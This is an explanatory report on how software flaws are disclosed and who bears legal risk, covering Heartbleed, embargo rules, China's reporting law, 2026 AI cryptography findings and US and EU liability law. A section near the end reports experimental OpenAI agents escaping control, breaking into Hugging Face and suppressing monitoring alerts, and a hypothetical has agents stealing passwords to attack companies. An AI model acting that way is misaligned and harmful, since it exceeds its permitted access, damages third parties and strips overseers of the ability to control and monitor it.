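In 2014, one company fixed the Heartbleed flaw on its own servers up to 17 days before the public heard of it, and nobody had authority over the order in which others found out. Where governments have taken an interest since then, they have tended to be among the first to find out.

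### How Heartbleed worked

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Two computers with an encrypted connection can check that it is still working by exchanging a "heartbeat". One sends a short piece of text and a number giving its length, and the other sends the same text back. From March 2012, OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the text. Somebody could send a single letter, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the letter followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. They could repeat this as often as they liked without leaving a trace in ordinary logs.

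The memory might hold passwords, or the private key that a website uses to prove it is genuine. A thief with the key could impersonate the site even after its owners had installed the patch, so the owners also had to make a new key and get a new certificate, the digital document that links the key to the site. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. A site that patched before attackers knew of the flaw avoided most of this trouble.

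### Seventeen days in 2014

The Sydney Morning Herald worked out who knew what from mailing lists and interviews. *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, by bennyboy64, summarised its findings for the technology site Slashdot. The table combines these findings with other published timelines, which differ by a day on the date of the second discovery.

| Date (2014) | Who learned of the flaw | How |
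|---|---|---|
| By 21 March | Google | Its researcher Neel Mehta found the flaw, and Google patched its own servers |
| By 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | Somebody told it privately |
| 1 April | The OpenSSL team | Google reported the flaw |
| 2 or 3 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing company | Its engineers found the flaw independently |
| 4 April | Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare | Somebody in the OpenSSL community told it |
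| 7 April, early hours | SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux, which distribute operating systems | Red Hat, another distributor, sent them details |
| 7 April, 17:27 UTC | Everyone | OpenSSL published a patch and an advisory |

Facebook also patched early, according to an account by the security company Secunia in Information Security Buzz. Amazon's cloud business and Yahoo got no advance notice.

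OpenSSL had planned to publish details of the flaw on 9 April. Red Hat, acting for the OpenSSL team, told the distributors' private mailing list that a flaw existed and invited members to ask for details. Four members asked in time. Ubuntu, Gentoo and Google's Chromium project also asked, but by bennyboy64's account the Red Hat employee answering requests was asleep in India, and OpenSSL published before he woke up.

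The second discovery had upset the plan. Codenomicon reported its finding to Finland's national team, NCSC-FI, and asked it to coordinate the disclosure. Solar Designer (2014) pointed out in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* that the company registered heartbleed.com on 5 April. But NCSC-FI reached the OpenSSL team only a couple of hours before the advisory came out. Most timelines say Codenomicon contacted NCSC-FI on about 3 April, which would mean NCSC-FI had the report for about four days before contacting OpenSSL. However, Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian understood that NCSC-FI had not known about the flaw that week.

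For several days, two groups were preparing to announce the same flaw in OpenSSL without knowing of each other. When the OpenSSL team learned that someone else had found it, they judged that attackers might soon find it too, and published that day. Distributors then had to build and test their packages while attackers read the same advisory. An intruder took the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency before the agency shut down its website.

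### What the parties said for themselves

The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reported critics' complaints that Google had waited at least 11 days before telling OpenSSL about the flaw and had not told rivals such as Yahoo. Willy Susilo, a professor at the University of Wollongong, called the company "very selfish in this particular instance". Google may have spent part of the delay preparing the fix, since OpenSSL's advisory thanked two Google engineers for that work. But Google also patched its own servers during those days, and at least one other company seems to have learned of the flaw before OpenSSL's maintainers did.

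About half an hour after the advisory, Cloudflare announced that it had fixed the flaw the week before, and described this as responsible disclosure. It was responsible towards Cloudflare's customers, but seemed less so to Debian's developers, who were still trying to work out how much memory an attacker could usefully read. eWeek's *Heartbleed saga continues* called the whole disclosure "disjointed".

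NCSC-FI defended itself by saying that it had taken on the job of contacting OpenSSL and the affected vendors, and that others released the details before it had finished. This is true, but it also means that the only official coordinator involved had almost no effect on who was told.

The OpenSSL team explained its reasons most fully in a security policy it published that September. It argued that too many organisations used OpenSSL for it to tell them all, and that every extra recipient made a leak more likely. Most websites get OpenSSL from whoever supplies their operating system, so telling those suppliers would protect the most people. The team refused to sell advance notice. It also objected to companies using early access as advertising by telling customers they would have been safe a week earlier if they had bought the service, as Cloudflare had more or less implied in its announcement.

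### The rules of the distributors' list

An embargo is a promise, usually without a contract, to keep a flaw secret until an agreed date. Whoever reports the flaw proposes the date, and the others who are told about it accept that date. If details leak or attacks begin, they publish early. Someone who breaks the promise may not be told about the next flaw.

Openwall's private "distros" list for operating-system distributors has the most detailed public rules, but it becomes involved near the end of the process. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle explained in August 2026 that software projects first check and fix a flaw, and only then contact the list so that distributors can test their packages. Perron (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, confirmed this on behalf of Akrites, a new Linux Foundation project that handles the earlier steps.

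To join, an organisation must distribute a Unix-like operating system to users outside the organisation. Repackaging somebody else's system is not normally enough. The applicant also needs at least a year's public record of fixing flaws within ten days of their becoming known, and an existing member, or an outsider with years of activity on the public list, must vouch for it. FIRST admitted response teams in a similar way in the 1990s.

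The list allows embargoes of up to 14 days, but Openwall prefers less than seven. Members have to share the work of running the list. They may pass details only to colleagues who need them to prepare the fix, and they may not patch their own servers first. Openwall makes an exception in rare, extreme cases for the machines that a distributor's users depend on most, but even then the change has to reveal as little as possible about the flaw. A member that patched all its own services early, as several companies did with Heartbleed, would probably be breaking this rule.

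Large companies still have an advantage. Amazon is on the list because it produces its own version of Linux, which its cloud customers run. A small hosting company that runs Debian cannot join, so it learns of the flaw when Debian makes it public.

### Are small circles worth it?

The main argument for telling few people is the risk of a leak. Suppose each person told has a 1% chance of letting the secret out. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 10 people and 63% with 100. The true figure is unknown and people are not equally careless, but a group that included every large user of OpenSSL would be very unlikely to keep a secret for long.

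Heartbleed gives this argument some support. Researchers who searched traffic recorded at four sites found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it. A careful attacker could have exploited it elsewhere, but the people told early apparently kept the secret from criminals.

It is less clear from this argument which few should hear first. A distributor that gets a week's notice can protect millions of people who have never dealt with it directly, while a website with the same notice protects its own users and gains an advantage over competitors. Cloudflare and Akamai fall somewhere between, since they shield other companies' sites. By this standard, Ubuntu should have heard well before Facebook. Nobody in 2014 seems to have rejected that order on principle, but people told those they knew.

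The disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors that became public in January 2018, again benefited bigger companies. Intel had known since June 2017 and had told its large customers, including some in China. Smaller cloud companies and the US government found out from the press. Intel said it had seen no sign of attacks and had planned to brief officials before the agreed date, but the news leaked first. That explanation may well have been sincere, but a private company still decided when several governments would learn of flaws in most of their computers.

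The penalties are just as informal. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a Belgian researcher who had found a flaw in wifi encryption, reluctantly let the developers of the OpenBSD operating system release their fix early. He later regretted this, because others could have worked out the flaw from the fix, and said he would tell OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. His reasoning was sensible, but OpenBSD's users, who had done nothing wrong, would get less protection and had nobody to appeal to.

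In most of these cases, the realistic alternative to telling a small group first was telling everyone at once, so I would not call this an argument against small groups.

Published admission rules such as Openwall's make the choice of members less arbitrary, because a rejected applicant can see which test it failed, but they give the public no way to hold the members to account.

### When a state wants to hear first

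China regulates disclosure by law instead of leaving it to the finder's judgment. Rules in force since September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in one of its products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also bar finders from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

Chen Zhaojun's report of Log4Shell to Apache that November was allowed because Apache makes Log4j. But Chen's employer, Alibaba Cloud, did not promptly tell the ministry, which learned of the flaw from someone else. In December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information. The penalty was mild, but it showed other Chinese companies what the ministry expected. It is debatable whether Alibaba Cloud had broken the rules, because the two-day duty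 covers a company's own products, and the rules only encourage reporting flaws in others' products.

If Alibaba Cloud had reported Log4Shell within two days, the ministry would have known about it some 13 days before the public. The ministry could have used the time to protect Chinese networks, which is a legitimate aim for a government. It could also have used the flaw to break into foreign networks, a possibility that worried the Cyber Safety Review Board in its review of Log4Shell. In 2023 work for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry could reach China's Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad.

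American officials face the same temptation with flaws their own agencies find. The NSA kept a Windows flaw to itself for years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. WannaCry spread through that flaw. The US government has an internal procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose. It does not require private finders to report to it first, though two of them chose to in 2026.

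### Two cryptographic disclosures in one week

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of its Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods based on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. NIST chose two such methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards that should withstand future quantum computers. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The findings are unrelated, and the companies handled them very differently.

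| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders known to have heard before the public | Several academic and industry cryptographers, from 16 November | The US government, on a date the companies have not given |
| What the companies published | Four papers, with computer-checked proofs | The existence of the weaknesses, but no methods or names of algorithms |
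| Who assessed the danger in public | The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) | US agencies, without giving details |
| Can other experts check the assessment? | Yes | No |

One of the papers contains a new quantum attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why it does not endanger the standards. The attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each component of the lattice. For very large *n*, this is far faster than earlier attacks. But the standards fix *n* at 256 and add components for greater security, and at that size the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. CIRG still expected others to improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level they could manage, and asked NIST to standardise alternatives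 based on different mathematics.

This work was useful, and a proof checker could not have done it, because a bank cannot decide whether to change its plans just from knowing that a theorem is correct. CIRG's standing to do the work rested entirely on its members' reputations. It lists 21 members, mostly at American and European universities, who serve in a personal capacity. When Otto (2026) reported on the new group in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, CIRG's website did not explain how the group chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

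The website and the first assessment also don't name whoever convened the group. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew public attention to the group, then wrote that it was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". Anthropic had given the results to several of the group's members two weeks before they published their assessment. None of this shows that the company created the group or influenced its conclusions. The papers are public, so a cryptographer who suspects that CIRG was too gentle can redo the analysis. The missing information would matter much more if the group ever vouched for findings that nobody else could see.

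Rumours of a breakthrough were already circulating, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The sudden appearance of a website listing famous cryptographers and a "forthcoming" statement unintentionally made the rumours worse. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that people took evidence of coordination as evidence of catastrophe, and wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. Knodel has a point, but the labs' announcement two days after the article weakens the case for patience, because the labs did hold an important secret about cryptography, even though the rumours had the details wrong.

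In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when". They said they would not publish their methods. They considered the matter urgent because AI is advancing quickly and American labs are not the only ones doing such research. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards, which both companies now plan to move to in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

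Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was with Heartbleed. A patch for OpenSSL took days to prepare, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government systems takes years, and publishing a method now would expose all of them in the meantime. People who haven't been told the method also know what to do, because the remedy is a set of public standards, whereas Yahoo could not have protected itself in 2014 without hearing about Heartbleed.

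The NSA was among those told early, and it both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. Anyone who has stored encrypted messages may be able to read them later if a weakness turns out to be practical to exploit. A user in Brazil or India therefore has much the same reason to worry about this arrangement as an American has to worry about China's reporting rule. There are real differences, since the companies chose to report, whereas Chinese law compels it, and the US government did warn everyone publicly. But the foreign user still can't confirm that the information was used only for defence.

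Outsiders could not tell how serious the weaknesses were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called the weaknesses "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments may be right if the danger is serious but not immediate. Someone deciding which systems to replace first would still want to know which algorithms the labs had weakened.

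### Why no international body decides

An obvious remedy would be a body that all countries trusted to receive such findings, but none exists. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) offer an explanation in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*. They find that informal institutions, which they define as those with neither a founding treaty or charter nor a permanent secretariat, dominate international cybersecurity. For example, a group of government experts at the United Nations has met in six rounds since 2004 without getting its own secretariat. It produced eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour.

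They give two main causes. One is rivalry between states. The United States and its European partners traditionally opposed a binding treaty, and in the early years Washington did not want to limit an advantage it thought it had. Russia and China wanted a treaty, largely to constrain the Americans, and also wanted control over online content. A third group, including India, Brazil and South Africa, does not consistently side with either. The other cause is that private companies own and run much of the internet, so their technical standards become rules in practice whatever governments agree. Sukumar and colleagues add that informal arrangements can perpetuate themselves by shaping what states expect of one another, and they regard accountability as a serious concern.

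The first cause, rivalry between states, fits the disclosure of flaws quite well. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to report an unpublished flaw to a body in which the other has a seat. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because informal channels also prevailed where there was no rivalry. Finland had an official coordinator ready to handle Heartbleed, yet most of the early recipients learned of the flaw through private contacts. Google could also have told OpenSSL sooner without a treaty.

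States can sometimes reach formal agreement despite their rivalries, as they did when the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024. On unpublished flaws, however, they have agreed only on one of the eleven voluntary norms, under which they should encourage responsible reporting and share remedies. The norm does not specify who should be told about a flaw first.

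## Who is legally liable when a response goes wrong?

Someone who learns of a flaw early may want to test strangers' machines for it, release a hurried fix, share lists of victims, or agree on a plan with competitors. Different laws govern each of these acts. Companies usually have the most to lose. Public agencies have the most protection, but they need legal authority to act. Volunteers often depend on prosecutors and companies choosing not to take legal action against them.

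The table shows how the four kinds of responder stand under US law.

| Risk | Main law | Lone volunteer | Ad hoc coalition | Company | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Risks charges and lawsuits, though federal policy favours good-faith research | Each member has the same risks, and planning together can be a crime in itself | Can get customers' permission by contract | Law enforcement and intelligence agencies are exempt for authorised work |
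| Faulty fix or warning | Negligence and contract law; Federal Tort Claims Act for federal agencies | Relies on licence terms that disclaim liability | Claimants would sue members or their employers | Contracts cap most claims, but perhaps not gross negligence | Largely immune |
| Unlawful data sharing | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; privacy laws | Immune if the sharing meets the Act's conditions | Same | Same, but may also owe customers confidentiality | May use what it receives only for listed purposes |
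| Collusion | Sherman Act | Cannot collude alone | The group's agreement may itself be illegal | Can owe triple damages | Federal agencies are outside the Act |

### Breaking in to help

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to send it a program that causes damage. Robert Morris, who released the 1988 worm, was the first person a jury convicted under this law. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court held that prosecutors only had to prove he meant to access the computers. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

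A Conficker volunteer who released a cure could not have relied on Morris's failed argument that he intended no damage, because the volunteer would still have intended to break in. The sinkholes were legally safer because the infected machines contacted them. A government agency can go further with a judge's approval. In April 2021, the FBI used a search warrant to delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of email servers without first asking the owners.

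Researchers who look for flaws have had more protection since May 2022, when the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test, investigate or correct a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. It does not cover finding a flaw to extort money from the owner.

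K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, warns researchers that this policy does not give them immunity. The policy is not a statute, so any administration can change it. Researchers cannot enforce it in court, and it does not change state computer-crime laws or stop a company from suing. The Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating an intrusion. A test that damages nothing can therefore still lead to a lawsuit if the owner hires experts to investigate.

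### How Dutch hackers went from prosecution to subsidy

Volunteers in the Netherlands gained protection even though the law against hacking stayed in force. *From Criminal to Crucial Participation* (Gardenier, 2025) traces the change from 1980 to 2022 through court records, parliamentary papers and newspapers.

Hacking was still legal in the Netherlands in 1985, when about 20 hackers were active there. That year some of them broke into the national public health institute and reached patients' data. One said he wanted to prove that the institute was badly protected. The minister of justice promised to make hacking a crime. Israël Samuel Herschberg, a computer science professor at Delft, objected that these hackers told system owners about a flaw, gave them time to repair it, and went public only if they didn't.

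The Computer Crime Act took effect in 1993 with a maximum sentence of four years in prison. The first person prosecuted had done no direct damage, although the system's operators had to reconfigure it. He spent 38 days in detention before his trial and received a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of 5,000 guilders. Some hackers then gave up, while others carried on in secret and sometimes reported flaws anonymously through journalists.

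The courts were more sympathetic to researchers in 2008. A team at Radboud University had found a flaw in a chip made by the Dutch company NXP and used in access systems for buildings, Dutch trains and the London metro. They told NXP seven months before they planned to publish, and NXP sued to stop them. The judge allowed publication, finding that the unsafe chip had created the danger and that publicising such flaws was in the public interest.

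Prosecutors now tolerate hacking under conditions taken from a 2013 criminal case. A patient noticed a doctor's weak password, which gave access to a health institution's records. He reported it but thought the institution was slow to reply, so he took the story to a local television station and downloaded anonymised patient data as evidence. The judge asked whether he had acted in the public interest, whether he had gone further than necessary, and whether he could have achieved the same result by milder means. The judge found that he had served the public interest but could have waited longer and did not need to download the data, and the court fined him €750.

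Prosecutors adopted the judge's three tests. The government also published a guideline that year encouraging companies to invite reports and promise not to press charges. Hackers disliked it because it protected them only at companies that made the promise. A revised policy in 2018 dropped that condition, so a hacker who passes the three tests should be safe from prosecution even if the organisation never invited reports. The minister of justice said in 2015 that since 2013 prosecutors had charged nobody who met the tests, and Gardenier found no exception in the available court cases up to 2022.

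In 2019 volunteers founded the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which searches the internet for vulnerable systems and warns their owners. According to Gardenier, its members routinely break the Computer Crime Act but avoid prosecution because their code of conduct includes the three tests. The state came to rely on them partly because its own cyber security centre was responsible only for organisations the state classed as vital, such as water and electricity suppliers. The Dutch Safety Board found that volunteers had played "a crucial role" in the response to a 2020 crisis over flawed Citrix software. DIVD has received a temporary government subsidy since 2022.

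Some members of parliament wanted to give DIVD's volunteers a more formal role. However, a Dutch government body cannot scan other people's systems without a legal basis, so making DIVD official could have stopped the work that made it valuable. Parliament instead asked for a multi-year subsidy scheme. The volunteers could do more than an agency only because prosecutors tolerated their scanning, and a future government could withdraw that tolerance more easily than repeal a statute.

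The policy also binds only Dutch prosecutors, while the systems DIVD scans may be anywhere. Belgium gave researchers firmer protection in 2023 by writing it into law. Anyone may look for flaws there without permission, provided they report them promptly to the owner and the national cyber security centre and go no further than necessary. But they may not publish without the centre's consent, so Belgian researchers have less freedom to publish than the Radboud researchers won in court.

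### When the fix does the damage

American volunteers still lack the general "good samaritan exclusion" that the 1988 responders asked for. They rely mainly on open-source licences, nearly all of which offer the software "as is", without warranty. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers of non-profits and government bodies from claims of ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence. It does not cover someone acting alone, and members of a loose coalition would have to persuade a court that their group counted as a non-profit organisation.

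A licence also protects its author only against claims by people who use the software. The owners of the legitimate websites that the Conficker volunteers shut down by mistake had never accepted a licence from them. If they had sued, they would probably have sued the registry that blocked their domain name, since it was easy to identify and had money.

Companies normally use contracts to limit what customers can claim, and a lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike is testing how far those limits go. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at more than $500 million, alleged gross negligence. It also alleged computer trespass, because it had turned off automatic updates and said CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let both claims proceed without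 deciding whether they were true. If the trespass claim succeeds, a company that pushes out an urgent fix may have to prove that each customer agreed to receive it.

Federal agencies face much less legal risk. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement and claims based on misrepresentation. A company that lost money by following a mistaken alert from CISA would therefore probably have no case. This makes it easier for the agency to warn people early, but the people who act on a mistaken warning bear the losses.

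### What Europe asks of maintainers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the responsibility for flawed software on whoever sells it. Suppose a camera company builds picread, the image library from the earlier example, into its products. As a manufacturer under the Act, the company is responsible for the security of the whole camera, including picread. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. Picread's two volunteer maintainers have no duties under the Act as long as they do not run picread as a business. People who only contribute code to someone else's project also have no duties under the Act.

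Foundations come under a separate category, the "open-source software steward". This is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation seems to qualify. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine them. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

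Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. From December 2027, stewards will also have to report, to the extent that they take part in development.

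This duty gives European governments less advance knowledge than China's rules give its government, because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It would probably have given them little or no early notice of Heartbleed or Log4Shell, since nobody had confirmed an attack through either flaw before it became public.

A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. If a defective program destroys someone's property or personal data, they can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity. European law therefore excludes unpaid maintainers from the rules for sellers, which gives them much of what the 1988 responders wanted, but it does not protect a volunteer who breaks into a machine to fix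 it.

### Sharing the evidence

Responders often exchange lists of infected machines, which identify each machine by its internet address. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, such an address can be personal data, so volunteers and companies alike need a legal ground to share it. Network security counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, but the sharing must be strictly necessary and proportionate. A Conficker-style group working in Europe today would need to justify sending its full list to a registry abroad.

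American law is more generous. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency with the same initials, CISA, lets private parties exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and defences with one another and the government. It also bars lawsuits over the exchange. The parties must share the information for cybersecurity and first remove personal information that they know is irrelevant. The Act's definition of a private entity includes individuals and private groups, so a volunteer network can qualify. The Act does not authorise anyone to break into or damage somebody else's system.

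K&L Gates adds that the Act exempts information shared with the government from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also mentions protection from regulatory enforcement. Neither firm treats these benefits as automatic. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that opened in July 2026 for flaws found by AI, passes some reports to a platform that CERT/CC runs at Carnegie Mellon. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the government.

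Congress wrote the Act with an expiry date and has struggled to renew it. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, though K&L Gates' wording implies there were more. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported the latest extension, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) specifies that Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September 2026, keeps the Act in force until 11 December. On 5 December, companies therefore still had the Act's protection, but it would expire in less than a week unless Congress extended it again.

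Banks, utilities and other industries want the cyber threat-sharing law extended to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee handling the bill, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. That demand is a bigger obstacle than disagreement about sharing threat information.

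If the Act lapses, it still protects companies for information they shared while it was in force, but they would have to decide what to share afterward without that protection. Wiley suggests that contract terms might replace some of it. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it could not stop an outsider from suing over leaked data, and a coalition only a few days old is unlikely to have one.

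### The antitrust suit over slowing AI

The 2015 Act also protects competitors from antitrust liability when they share threat information or help one another deal with an attack. The main federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Without the 2015 Act, competitors could still cite a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law.

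On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law, seeking to represent subscribers across the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that the companies thereby agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions.

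Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

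The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but their leaders had already discussed the legal risk. Amodei had suggested the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but thought OpenAI could begin work without waiting for an exemption.

A court would first have to decide whether there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs cannot get a case to trial just by showing that competitors behaved alike. Publicly endorsing a rival's proposal goes further than that, but a company can endorse an idea without committing to carry it out. If the plaintiffs proved a commitment, the companies might struggle to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, reasoning that Congress had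 already decided in favour of competition.

Firms that respond jointly to an incident therefore need to be careful about what they agree to. Suppose one lab's AI agents steal passwords and attack other companies. The lab could tell its rivals which passwords and methods the agents had used, and the 2015 Act would probably protect the exchange. If the labs all agreed to stop training similar models for a month, the Act would be much less help, since it does not permit exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning". A lab that paused alone, or because the government ordered it to, would face less legal risk. Each lab might therefore be legally safest deciding separately, even when a pause would achieve little unless they all joined it.

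### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

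The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, misled the public about its precautions, and obstructed the state's investigation.

By mid-November, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri had told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. Even if other labs have the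 same problem, that would not by itself show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, as well as any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They would be far higher if it counted every user misled by a false assurance.

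The case matters to firms that respond together partly because of what investigators can demand. The attorney general's subpoenas covered OpenAI's messages to outsiders about security incidents, and Bonta objects in the complaint that the company supplied only redacted copies of a few dozen. He also cites OpenAI's published findings, including one that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A company that writes a frank account for a victim or a rival lab must now expect a prosecutor to read it. Saying little is also risky, since Bonta contrasts the more than 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

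The 2015 Act would not solve this problem for a firm whose own systems caused the harm, because it protects sharing information about an attack, not the conduct that led to it. The victim and the outside experts face less legal risk, unless they create a new danger. Investigators may need to rerun the model with its safeguards off to understand how the agents escaped, which could create such a danger. If California's theory succeeds, each firm that helped run the test could have to show that it had contained the model properly.

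## Which lasts longer, a volunteer network or an institution?

Recent history gives only weak support to the common expectation that an official body, with its budget and permanent staff, will outlast a group that depends on spare time. Volunteers kept OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed, going for about 15 years on very little money, and it now has full-time staff. In 2025 the US government dismissed its entire Cyber Safety Review Board in one day and nearly let the contract for the world's main list of software flaws run out. Volunteer networks have their own weakness, which is that outsiders rarely notice when the volunteers are exhausted. In 2024 an impostor who had gained a tired maintainer's trust added a backdoor, or hidden means of access, to XZ Utils, a compression program that most versions of Linux include.

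### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

When Heartbleed became public in April 2014, eleven developers maintained OpenSSL, only one of them full-time. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that the foundation handling the project's contracts had received $2,000 in donations the year before. The programming magazine acmqueue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, for a codebase of more than half a million lines.

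That makes OpenSSL look poorer than it was, because the foundation also sold consulting, though never more than $1 million in a year. But customers mostly paid for features they wanted, and hardly anyone paid for a review of old code. The project was also short of people. Steve Marquess, who managed the foundation's money, had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was working on, because the few qualified developers had other jobs and families.

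In one week after Heartbleed, about 200 people donated a total of roughly $9,000, enough to pay for 36 hours at the foundation's consulting rate. Marquess wanted companies and governments to fund at least six full-time team members. He told Communications of the ACM that interest in funding had never been higher but that nothing was final.

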